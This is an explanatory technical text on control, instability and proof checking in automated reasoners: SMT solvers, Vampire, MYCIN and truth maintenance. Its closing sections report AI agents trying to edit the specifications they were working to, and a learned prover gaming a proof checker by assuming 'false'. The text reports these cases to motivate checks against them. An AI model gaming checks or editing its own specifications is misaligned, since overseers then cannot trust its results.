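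SWI-Prolog can run a goal under a depth limit and report an exceeded limit separately from an ordinary failure. A programmer who treats the two results the same way can't tell a search that was cut off from one that finished without finding a proof.

### Rules that delete facts

Ordinary inference only adds conclusions, but a production rule can also delete facts that other rules need. Suppose an online shop has two rules:

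- If the total is over £100 and the customer has had no discount, take 10 per cent off.
- If the customer has a £20 voucher, subtract £20 and delete the voucher.

A customer with a voucher orders goods for £110. If the discount rule runs first, the total falls to £99 and then to £79. If the voucher rule runs first, the total falls to £90 and stays there, because the discount rule no longer applies. The price therefore depends on the engine's conflict resolution, which picks the next rule to run.

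A set of rules is confluent if every order of running them leads to the same final state. If the rules are sure to stop, the builder can check that whenever two rules could run next, the program can still reach a common state after either choice, without comparing whole sequences. The shop's rules fail this check because no rule applies at £79 or at £90.

The shop can write the order into its pricing policy. It can also calculate the discount from the original price. The customer then gets £11 and £20 off in either order and pays £79.

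### Skipped evidence

MYCIN gave each conclusion a number for how strongly the evidence supported it. In its original scheme, if two pieces of evidence with strengths a and b both supported a conclusion, or both opposed it, their combined strength was a + b(1 − a). The conclusion's certainty was the total strength of the evidence for it minus the total strength of the evidence against it. A rule that depended on the conclusion could use it only if that certainty was above 0.2.

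Suppose two rules support an infection with strengths 0.4 and 0.5, and one rule counts against it with strength 0.6:

| Rules that run | Evidence for | Evidence against | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| All except the 0.5 rule | 0.4 | 0.6 | −0.2 |
| All except the rule against | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 |

Skipping the contrary rule raises the certainty from 0.1 to 0.7, so later rules would treat the infection as established. The rules that ran are all correct, but the program left out evidence it had.

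Davis's meta-rules can delete or reorder rules. With graded evidence, deleting a rule can change the result, but reordering does not if every rule still runs, because the formula gives the same total in any order.

A builder can estimate how much skipping a rule would change the answer. If the evidence for a conclusion is already 0.95, another supporting rule of strength 0.3 adds only 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.015. Skipping that rule is fairly safe, unless it would move the certainty across the 0.2 threshold.

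### How renaming a variable can break a proof

Control can also cause trouble when the engine is sound and uses ordinary logic. Program verifiers such as Dafny, F* and Verus send queries to an SMT solver. Each query contains background statements and the negation of a property the programmer wants to prove. If the solver doesn't find a contradiction, it may run out of time, or stop early and return "unknown".

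A query is unstable if harmless changes, such as renaming a variable or reordering the statements, affect whether the solver finds the proof. Renaming a variable may then break a proof in somebody else's code.

*Towards SMT Solver Stability via Input Normalization* (Amrollahi, Preiner and colleagues, 2024) describes interviews that produced a ranking of more than 100 problems with SMT solvers. Instability came second, behind the lack of useful information when a solver fails. Many users said they would accept a slower solver if it was more stable.

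Solvers often break ties between equally good choices by the order of the statements, and sometimes by names. A different tie-break can lead to a very different search. Cebeci, Bjørner and colleagues (2025), in *A Conjecture Regarding SMT Instability*, reduced one failure to two statements:

- A(0) or B(0) holds.
- For every x, neither A(x) nor B(x) holds.

These obviously contradict each other. But the general statement's trigger is A(x), so Z3 applies it only if it takes A(0) into account. To save work, Z3 ignores any part of a statement that makes no difference in the case it is considering. Its first guess then determines the result:

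| First guess | What happens next | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A(0) is true | Z3 takes A(0) into account and applies the general statement | Proof |
| A(0) is false | B(0) must be true, so Z3 ignores A(0) | Unknown |
| B(0) is true | Z3 ignores A(0) | Unknown |
| B(0) is false | A(0) must be true, so Z3 applies the general statement | Proof |

Z3 succeeds half the time if all four guesses are equally likely, but Cebeci and colleagues had to modify Z3 to make them so. In the ordinary version, the wording of the query can determine the guess, so trying other random seeds may reveal nothing.

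In another of their examples, Z3 had to confirm seven powers of two, the largest being 2⁶⁴, for a Dafny query. Z3 works out each power from the one below, but Dafny's depth setting allowed only 32 such steps. Z3 could reach 2⁶⁴ only by reusing steps from the smaller powers, so its success depended on the order in which it explored the cases. Doubling the setting made the query stable.

### The Mariposa study of 2023

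Zhou, Bosamiya and colleagues (2023), in *Mariposa*, measured how common instability was in 17,043 queries from six finished verification projects. They made three kinds of harmless changes: shuffling the statements, renaming the symbols and changing the solver's random seed. For each kind, they tested 60 versions of each query, with a limit of 60 seconds per version.

They classed a query as stable if the solver succeeded on at least 95 per cent of versions, unsolvable if it succeeded on fewer than 5 per cent, and unstable in between. They used a statistical test to allow for the limited sample, and some queries remained inconclusive. A query also counted as unstable if the three kinds of change gave different verdicts. They did not count mixed results as unstable if the successful runs averaged 48 seconds or more, because the failures might then be due to a tight time limit.

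Sixty versions are enough to support a verdict of "stable", because if the true success rate were only 95 per cent, the probability of all 60 succeeding would be 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6 per cent.

With the latest Z3 at the time, 2.6 per cent of the queries were unstable. Komodo, a security program written in Dafny, had the highest rate of any project, at 5.0 per cent. Another team had rebuilt part of Komodo using only a logic in which reasoning is sure to end, and that version's rate was 0.5 per cent. Leaving out the features that the rebuilt version lacks reduced the Dafny rate only to 4.3 per cent. The two versions differ in other ways, but the gap is some evidence that a restricted language makes proofs more stable.

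Zhou and colleagues found 285 queries that were stable in one version of Z3 but unstable in a later one. They traced 192 of these to two small code changes that affected how Z3 orders the parts of either-or statements.

In the two projects with reported results for longer runs, raising the time limit to 150 seconds made more queries solvable but left the unstable share about the same. Changing only the random seed missed most of the instability. Of the unstable Komodo queries, 36.9 per cent proved unstable only under shuffling, 6.8 per cent only under renaming and 3.9 per cent only under new seeds.

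### Newer measurements

These rates describe old versions of Z3 and finished projects, whose programmers had probably already repaired the worst proofs. In *Instability Track for SMT-COMP*, Shah, Zhou and colleagues (2025) give a rate of 1 per cent for projects written in Verus, which is still about 50 unstable queries in a project with 5,000. They propose that the annual solver competition reward stability as well as speed.

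They also report that most failed versions either return "unknown" quickly or run out of time. They attribute the quick failures to applying general statements too seldom, and the time-outs to applying them too often. A builder should count these failures separately, because they need different repairs.

Evans, Hansen and Shorter (2026), in *Quantifying SMT Solver Instability for Formal Verification*, tested 60,000 shuffled queries with Z3 and another solver, cvc5. The queries came from two other methods of checking programs and from the solver competition. To compare easy and hard queries, they used the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the running times divided by their mean. For example, times of 2, 2, 2 and 30 seconds have a mean of 9 and a standard deviation of 14, so the coefficient is about 1.6. Multiplying all four times by 100 would give the same coefficient.

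Evans and colleagues called a query unstable if they were 95 per cent confident that the coefficient was at least 1. If some versions timed out, they used success rates instead. In random samples, the unstable share ranged from 0 to 9 per cent, depending on the solver and the source. Among queries chosen because at least one solver had timed out on them, the share reached 29 per cent. These figures can't be compared directly with Mariposa's, because Evans and colleagues allowed 20 minutes per query and could call a query unstable even if every version succeeded.

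Solving times also varied more for harder queries. One query took nearly 16 minutes with the original order and almost no time with the best order. A builder could therefore run several shuffled copies for a short time each, as a schedule does with strategies.

### Remedies

Unneeded background statements seem to be a major cause of instability. In *Context Pruning for More Robust SMT-based Program Verification*, Zhou, Bosamiya and colleagues (2024) attribute 78 per cent of the instability in existing verification queries to such statements. *Tunable Automation in Automated Program Verification* (2025) reports a weaker effect in Verus, where adding background facts slightly increased instability in three of four projects and reduced it in the fourth.

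Amrollahi and colleagues tried to undo harmless changes, such as shuffled statements and renamed symbols, before the solver starts. Their program sorts the statements by structure, ignoring names, and then gives the symbols standard names. Doing this perfectly would make all shuffled and renamed versions of a problem identical, but it is as hard as deciding whether two networks have the same structure. That problem has no known polynomial-time method, so their program only approximates a perfect result.

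Amrollahi and colleagues report that this significantly improved stability. *Cazamariposas* (Zhou, Shah and colleagues, 2025) reports that it reduced instability by 20 per cent on one set of Mariposa queries, but increased it by 76 per cent on another and by 4 per cent overall. Even a perfect standard form would guarantee only that all versions get the same result, and they may all fail if the standard order suits the solver badly.

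*Cazamariposas* instead describes a tool that repairs individual queries. The tool compares a version of the query that succeeds with one that fails, and looks for general statements that the solver applied too often or too seldom. It then deletes a suspect statement or adds particular instances of it, and tests whether the new query is stable. These repairs are safe because everything the new query assumes was already in the old one or follows from it. The tool repaired 70 per cent of 615 unstable queries from 12 projects, and 87 per cent of the repairs involved only one general statement.

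*A Deeper Look at Depth* (Cebeci, Bjørner and colleagues, 2026) corrected a fault in Z3's depth limit. Z3 gives each term a depth, and a general statement can add more than 1 to it. Suppose the limit is 3 and a proof needs one more step, of size 1, from the term f(2). Z3 has room for that step if it reached f(2) by two steps of size 1, but not if it reached f(2) by a single step of size 3. The old Z3 could therefore succeed or fail depending on which route it took first. The new method lowers a term's recorded depth when Z3 finds a route whose steps add up to less.

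They tested it on 55 queries from Mariposa's unstable set, with 100 versions of each. The number of "unknown" results fell from 489 to 29, and the number of queries that gave both proofs and "unknown" fell from 27 to 4. Time-outs fell only from 1,813 to 1,779, so nearly a third of the versions still failed. The correction has been part of Z3 since version 5.0.

Cebeci and colleagues believe most instability comes from faults that engineers can fix. In their 2025 study of 11 unstable queries, they blamed solver bugs for six, poor settings for two and mistaken expectations about triggers for three. But they did not choose the queries systematically, and each took several days to diagnose. *Sundance* (2026), which presents a small new solver for program verification, concludes that no earlier technique fully solves the problem.

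### A test procedure

A builder can use much the same method to test any reasoning program:

1. Collect questions like those the program will receive, including some whose answer is "this does not follow". Run each one unchanged.
2. Run versions with the statements shuffled, and others with the symbols renamed.
3. Run the original questions with different random seeds, and record each seed.
4. Repeat the runs with half the limit and with double the limit.
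5. For each kind of change, report the share of questions whose outcome changes.

The possible outcomes are "proved", "disproved", "search ended without a proof" and "limit reached". A change from "proved" to "limit reached" is a lost answer. A change from "proved" to "disproved" is more serious, and the builder should look for a bug, contradictory data or a conclusion drawn from the failure to find a proof.

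The total number of solved questions can hide changes in which questions are solved. Suppose the old policy solves 150 of 200 questions, and the new one solves 12 that the old one missed but fails on 10 that the old one solved. The total rises only to 152, but the outcome has changed for 11 per cent of the questions. Similarly, Chvalovský and colleagues report that Vampire's default strategy solved 8,574 problems without shuffling and 8,511 with it. The totals differ by only 63, but the outcome may have changed for many more problems.

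Some of the changes after switching policies may have nothing to do with the policy, so the builder should run both policies on the same shuffled versions. If shuffling alone changes 3 per cent of outcomes under the old policy, a 3 per cent change after switching to the new one isn't good evidence that the policies differ.

The number of versions matters too. If a question fails in 5 per cent of versions, a test of ten versions will miss the problem about 60 per cent of the time. Testing 60 versions reduces that chance to less than 5 per cent.

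Shuffling is a fair test only if the order isn't meant to affect the answers. In a Prolog program with cuts, or a production system that relies on the order of its rules, shuffling can change what the program is supposed to do. A changed answer then shows that the program depends on its order, and the builder has to decide whether that was intentional.

The test can also miss instability. Cebeci and colleagues studied 11 queries, five of which Mariposa had classed as unsolvable because every version it tried failed, but other harmless edits made those five succeed. For a learned policy, shuffled versions of familiar questions won't show whether it fails on questions from new sources, so the test needs to include some of those too.

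### Limits in instructions and limits in seconds

A time limit in seconds can change outcomes even when the question and the policy stay the same, because programs that share a computer compete for memory and each gets less done per second. A limit on processor instructions instead stops the program after a fixed amount of its own work.

Chvalovský and colleagues ran 120 copies of Vampire at once on a machine with 128 cores. They limited each to 32 billion instructions, which took about 12 seconds at roughly 2.7 billion per second. Suppose a proof needs 28 billion instructions, and competition for memory slows the prover to 2 billion per second. A 12-second limit would stop the prover after 24 billion instructions, before it found the proof. Under the instruction limit, it would find the proof after 14 seconds.

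To record the choices in a successful search that had used shuffling, they had to rerun it with the same random seed. The rerun needed a higher limit because recording takes extra work.

Some solvers offer resource counters, but Zhou and colleagues chose seconds for Mariposa because such counters can leave out part of the work and may differ between versions. A count of processor instructions covers all the program's work, but it depends on the compiled program and the type of processor, and it can vary slightly between identical runs.

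An instruction limit can't make a search repeatable if the policy depends on elapsed time. For example, a prover that discards clauses according to its recent speed may discard different ones on a busy machine. Elapsed time also matters to users. The builder should therefore compare policies under an instruction limit, then test the chosen policy under a limit in seconds on the kind of machine that will run it.

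## Recording and checking what the reasoner did

Good test results don't settle a dispute about a particular answer. A client may ask whether a conclusion is justified, an auditor may ask which facts it depends on, and a doctor may ask why the program requested information about a patient's surgery. The program needs a different kind of record for each question.

### Is this conclusion justified?

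A prover can write out its proof, and a separate program, the proof checker, can verify every step. The checker needs only the finished steps, even though the search may have gone through millions of clauses under a control policy that nobody fully understands. *Apply All, Prove Once* (2026) points out that a formally verified checker lets users trust a particular run even if the solver has flaws.

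Proof checking is most advanced for SAT solvers, which work on statements built from "and", "or" and "not". If a solver finds values that make all the statements true, anyone can substitute them and see. If it reports that no such values exist, users need a proof. Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, gives an example with four clauses:

1. x or y
2. x or not y
3. not x or y
4. not x or not y

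The proof has two steps. Step 5 adds the clause "x", with the hint "1, 2". The checker assumes x is false. Clause 1 then makes y true, which contradicts clause 2, so x must be true. Step 6 adds the empty clause, with the hint "5, 3, 4". Clause 5 makes x true, and clause 3 then makes y true, which contradicts clause 4.

This format is called LRAT. An older format, DRAT, leaves out the hints, so its checker has to search for the clauses that justify each step. Because an LRAT checker doesn't search, it is small enough for people to prove it correct. *Scaling Zero Knowledge UNSAT Verification via Normalized Chaining* (2026) reports that checking an LRAT proof can now take less time than finding it.

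The main track of the annual SAT competition has required proofs since 2016. Philipp's verified checker accepted all 206 LRAT proofs in a test collection, the largest of them 4.6 gigabytes. On a single thread it was about as fast as the fastest unverified checker, though the timings come from one laptop that was also running other programs.

Checking takes much longer when the proof must show that no solution is better than the one the solver found. *Certified Branch-and-Bound MaxSAT Solving* (2025) reports that writing such proofs added a median of 19 per cent to the solving time, but that the checker finished checking only 485 of 695 proofs within its time and memory limits. It also describes the checking overhead as too high for practical use.

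### Coverage for SMT solvers and first-order provers

SMT proofs also need steps for arithmetic and for general statements. The solver cvc5's proof format has more than 660 rules. *Lean-SMT* (Mohamed, Mascarenhas and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of checking cvc5's proofs. Ethos is a fast checker, but users have to trust its written definitions of cvc5's rules. Lean-SMT translates each step into the language of Lean, so users only have to trust Lean's kernel, the small program that checks all Lean proofs.

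| Checker | Proofs from cvc5 | Accepted | Accepted without gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethos | 21,541 | 21,196 | 18,018 |
| Lean-SMT | 21,595 | 15,271 | 14,099 |

Ethos accepted 98 per cent of the proofs, but only 84 per cent were also complete, meaning that they left no step unjustified. An auditor should therefore ask what percentage of the proofs were complete as well as accepted.

Proof checking for other SMT solvers has different weaknesses. *PICID* (2025) notes that Carcara, a widely used checker for the Alethe proof format, is not itself formally verified. *Sundance* reports that its solver writes proofs with negligible overhead, but its checking tools can rely on other SMT solvers to confirm arithmetic steps, and users then have to trust those solvers.

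Philipp extended Z3 to write proofs with hints, and used these proofs to check all 3,726 queries that the program verifier Verus had generated for 20 software packages. Checking took about 22 minutes, roughly as long as the original verification. The proof format was built to cover these packages, so the 100% success rate doesn't show how well it would work on other software.

For first-order provers, the main difficulty is the number of inference rules. Vampire has about 200, and each needs its own translation into steps the checker accepts. In *Case Study*, Petković Komel, Rawson and Suda (2025) made Vampire write proofs for a checker called Dedukti. Writing the proofs added an average of 24.5 per cent to the work of finding them. Half the proofs took about 0.006 seconds or less to check, while the slowest took 43 minutes. Dedukti accepted every proof, but it did not check some kinds of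 step because nobody had translated them yet.

Bodingbauer, Hajdu and colleagues (2026), in *Lean on Vampire Proofs*, used Lean to check Vampire's proofs. Lean accepted 98 per cent of the proofs for problems already written as clauses and 85 per cent for problems in ordinary first-order notation, where it also has to check the conversion to clauses. Most of the failures were runs that reached Lean's five-minute limit.

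Later in 2026, Bodingbauer and Kovács's *Hammering with Vampire in Lean* presented a tool that lets Lean users call Vampire directly. Lean's kernel checks each proof, so users don't have to trust Vampire or the translation. The tool proved 96,289 of 196,083 theorems from Lean's mathematical library within 10 seconds each, including this check. The test was easier than everyday use because the tool received the premises used in the human proofs.

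### What can go wrong with a checked proof

Checkers can have bugs too. Philipp found three checkers that accepted "proofs" of contradictions that don't exist. One of them, drat-trim, treats a number with a leading zero as octal (base 8). Given the clauses "variable 8 is true" and "variable 10 is false", with the second written as −010, it read −010 as −8 and reported a contradiction. Using two separately written checkers makes it less likely that such a bug goes unnoticed.

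A proof can also be valid but solve the wrong problem. Philipp gave Sundance a file in which the only contradiction came from a temporary assumption that the file later withdrew. Sundance ignored the withdrawal and produced a valid proof of the contradiction for a different problem. A checker therefore has to read the original problem itself instead of relying on the solver's version.

Even a proof checker's final message needs checking. In one of Philipp's tests, a checker altered to print "verified" whenever it rejected a proof still passed its own formal verification, which didn't yet cover the printed message.

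A checked proof also shows only that the conclusion follows from its premises. If somebody has entered the wrong father for Rob, the program can give a valid proof of who his siblings are and still be wrong. Philipp recommends a trust manifest, a list of everything users still have to trust, such as the compiler, the part of the program that reads the input, and any step accepted without proof. If the checker rejects a proof, the report should be "not certified", which leaves open whether the conclusion is true.

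### What does it rest on?

A proof lists its premises, which is enough to show what one conclusion depends on at one moment. If the knowledge base keeps changing, the program also has to work out which stored conclusions each change affects. Truth maintenance does this by recording the reasons for every conclusion.

In *The Use of Dependency Relationships in the Control of Reasoning* (1976), Doyle calls a fact "in" if the program currently has a reason to believe it and "out" if it doesn't. A fact that is out need not be false, since the program may have no reason to believe its opposite either.

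His facts about Socrates can serve as an example. Suppose a program has the rule that humans are fallible, and its record contains four nodes:

| Node | Reason | At first | After a user withdraws "Socrates is human" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Socrates is Greek | A user entered it | In | In |
| Socrates is human | A user entered it | In | Out |
| Socrates is fallible | Socrates is human | In | Out |
| Some Greek is fallible | Socrates is Greek and fallible | In | Out |

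The program starts at the withdrawn fact and follows the recorded reasons to everything that depended on it. It doesn't have to repeat any other reasoning, and the first node stays as it was.

A conclusion can have several reasons. If a user had also recorded a mistake that Socrates made, and the program had used it to derive that he is fallible, the last two nodes would stay in. The program therefore has to keep every reason it finds.

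Reasons can also form a circle. Suppose the program has a second rule, that whatever is fallible is human. When the user withdraws "Socrates is human", that node still has "Socrates is fallible" as a reason, and the reason for "Socrates is fallible" is "Socrates is human". A program that checked only whether each node had a reason would keep both. Doyle requires well-founded support, which means a chain of reasons must lead back to something that doesn't depend on the conclusion. Neither node has such a chain, so both go out.

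In Doyle's system, a reason can also be that some other fact is out, so the program can assume something unless it has evidence to the contrary. For example, an accounting firm's program may conclude that companies A and E are independent because "A is linked to E" is out. If it later proves the link, it withdraws the conclusion and everything based on it. But truth maintenance doesn't search for the link. If the program stopped searching at a limit, the record should include that, so an auditor can find every conclusion that depends on an unfinished search.

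The same records can improve control. They show which earlier choices a failure depends on, so an engine can use them for selective backtracking. The program can also store impossible combinations of choices so that it never tries them again.

Theorem provers and SMT solvers can provide a simpler record, a list of the input statements that were enough for the proof. An auditor shouldn't assume that the conclusion depends on every statement in the list. If one turns out to be false, this proof fails, but the solver may find another that doesn't use it.

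### Why this line of reasoning and not another?

When MYCIN asked a doctor a question, the doctor could ask "why" and see the rule the program was trying to apply. William Clancey, who worked on the system at Stanford, found that this often left out the real reason for the question. For example, one meningitis rule required, among other conditions, that the patient be over 17 and an alcoholic. The age condition was there mainly to stop the program from asking whether a child was an alcoholic. MYCIN could display the condition but couldn't explain its purpose, because the rule didn't include it.

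In *Specifying Meta-Level Architectures for Rule-Based Systems*, Beetz (1987) finds the same mixture in a rule about stacked blocks. The rule's subject matter is that if block 1 is on block 2, then block 2 is under block 1. It also has two control conditions, that the program is in its starting phase and that it hasn't already stored the conclusion. An engine can't distinguish these from the subject-matter condition, so it can't leave them out of an explanation or explain them separately. Beetz quotes a developer's complaint about large rule sets of this kind: "It has behaviours, but we don't know why."

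In the early 1980s, Clancey and his colleagues rebuilt part of MYCIN as NEOMYCIN, which kept medical knowledge separate from diagnostic strategy. The strategy consisted of tasks, such as testing a hypothesis or refining it into more specific diseases. Each task had its own meta-rules, written without medical terms. One of them was that a patient who doesn't have a finding doesn't have any special case of it either.

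The medical knowledge included the fact that neurosurgery is a kind of surgery, so NEOMYCIN could check for past neurosurgery by first asking about surgery in general and skipping the narrower question if the answer was no. If the doctor asked the reason for the surgery question, the program could give its current task and the strategic rule, with the medical terms filled in. This explanation was accurate because the program had used that same rule to choose the question.

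Such an explanation doesn't show that the strategy is good. People who write strategic rules should therefore record their reasons, or a later developer will have the same trouble with the rules that Clancey had with the age condition.

### What no proof shows

A finished proof contains only the steps that led to the conclusion. Petković Komel and colleagues note, for example, that Vampire's rules for deleting clauses never appear in a proof. This does no harm when the prover finds a proof, but when it doesn't, it may have deleted a clause needed for one, and an auditor can find that out only if the program kept a log.

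For each question, the log should contain:

- which limit the program reached, and how many subgoals or clauses were still waiting
- which rules it skipped, and which meta-rule or estimate made it skip them
- which premises it discarded before the search, and under what setting
- the versions of the control policy, the engine and the knowledge base, and the random seed

Suppose the accounting firm's program stops after applying its ownership rules three times. The log entry could be "limit of 3 reached; still open: is D linked to E?" The firm's staff would then know to look up D's holdings.

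A prover with millions of clauses waiting can't log each one, but it can record totals and enough information to repeat the search. Repeating the search works only if the policy makes the same choices again. Vampire's Limited Resource Strategy can behave differently from one run to the next, and Petković Komel and colleagues replaced it with a simpler, more stable version in their experiments.

Recording can also disturb a search. When Philipp added proof-writing to the solver clingo, every new version had to give the same answers and search statistics as the original. Runs took about 16% longer. A builder can test a new log by comparing answers and search statistics the same way.

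### Reporting four outcomes

The program's reports to users should separate the same four outcomes as its tests:

| Report | What happened | What a user may conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Proved | The engine found a proof | The statement follows from the knowledge base |
| Refuted | The engine proved the opposite | The statement is false if the knowledge base is true |
| Search exhausted | The engine ran out of permitted steps | The statement does not follow, provided the control policy is complete |
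| Stopped at the limit | Time, memory or depth ran out | Nothing about the statement |

A result of "proved" or "refuted" should be recorded with whether a checker has accepted the proof. Some solvers run this check before they report a result. The version of SMTInterpol entered in the 2026 SMT competition does so for its proofs and also checks its solutions, except those to problems with general statements.

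"Search exhausted" is the easiest label to misread. *When Agda met Vampire* (2026) mentions that Vampire may stop without an answer under some incomplete settings, so the report should state whether any such setting was active. Where possible, it should also include a counterexample (a situation in which the knowledge base is true and the statement is false), which anyone can check without trusting the search.

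Separate labels also help developers. SMT-COMP's *Equality_LinearArith (Unsat Core Track)* (2025) lists time-outs and memory failures separately from the total of unsolved problems. In that division, cvc5 failed on 187 of 23,881 problems, of which 147 were time-outs and none were memory failures. The other 40 failed for some other reason, so a longer time limit may not help with them.

### Who may change the control rules

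A bad control rule can't make a sound engine prove something false, so a builder can let more people change the control rules than can change the knowledge base, the inference rules or the checker. But in some programs the conclusions depend on control, for example because the program treats a missing proof as evidence. There, the people responsible for the subject matter should approve a new control rule as they would a new medical or pricing rule.

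Philipp's project has a procedure for changing verification software that would also suit control policies. AI agents wrote all the code, and the system blocked their attempts to edit the specifications they were working to. Before any change was accepted, a separate agent reran all the tests from a clean copy. A new version became the default only after all the results had been recounted.

For a control policy, this means the author of a new rule shouldn't be able to edit the test questions or the expected answers. Somebody else should compare the old policy with the new one. The builder should also keep the old policy, to restore it if necessary and to repeat searches that somebody questions later.

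Philipp gives some evidence that authors' own tests aren't enough. One tool for checking translations reported complete success throughout six rounds of independent review, but it failed four of them. In another case, an automatic comparison passed because wrong file names had left it with no files to compare. A builder can guard against this by checking that the tests reject a policy that ought to fail, such as one that discards a premise needed for a known proof.

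The evidence comes from a single project. Philipp also warns that nearly all the agents used the same AI model, so a reviewer could easily share the author's mistakes. Two people from the same team may also make the same mistakes.

### When control is learned

Proof checking works just as well when a neural network has guided the search, but it has to be stricter, because training rewards the network for any proof the checker accepts. Philipp cites an earlier system whose model learned to add the assumption "false", from which any statement can be proved.

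A file that Lean accepts may still leave a step unproved, change the assumptions or add an axiom. *h1* (2026) describes an AI prover for Lean that guards against this with a separate checking program. The program takes only the source file from the AI system and compiles it afresh. It compares the result with a protected copy of the original statement, allows only approved axioms, and passes the new proofs through Lean's kernel again.

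Truth maintenance also works as before, since the reasons for a conclusion don't depend on how the program found them. Explaining the strategy is much harder. If a network guides Vampire, the log can show how far back in the queue a needed clause was, but not why the network ranked it so low. A doctor could disagree with NEOMYCIN's rule about broader findings, but a score doesn't include a reason she could dispute. A language model could write a plausible explanation afterwards, but it may be wrong because the prover didn't use it to make the choice.

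Changes to a network are also harder to review. A person can read an edited meta-rule and predict roughly which questions it will affect, but retraining a network can change any of its choices. The builder should therefore treat each retrained network as a new policy, run the full set of tests on it, and store it with a record of its training problems. It's also safer to let a network order clauses than delete them, because a bad score then only delays a clause.
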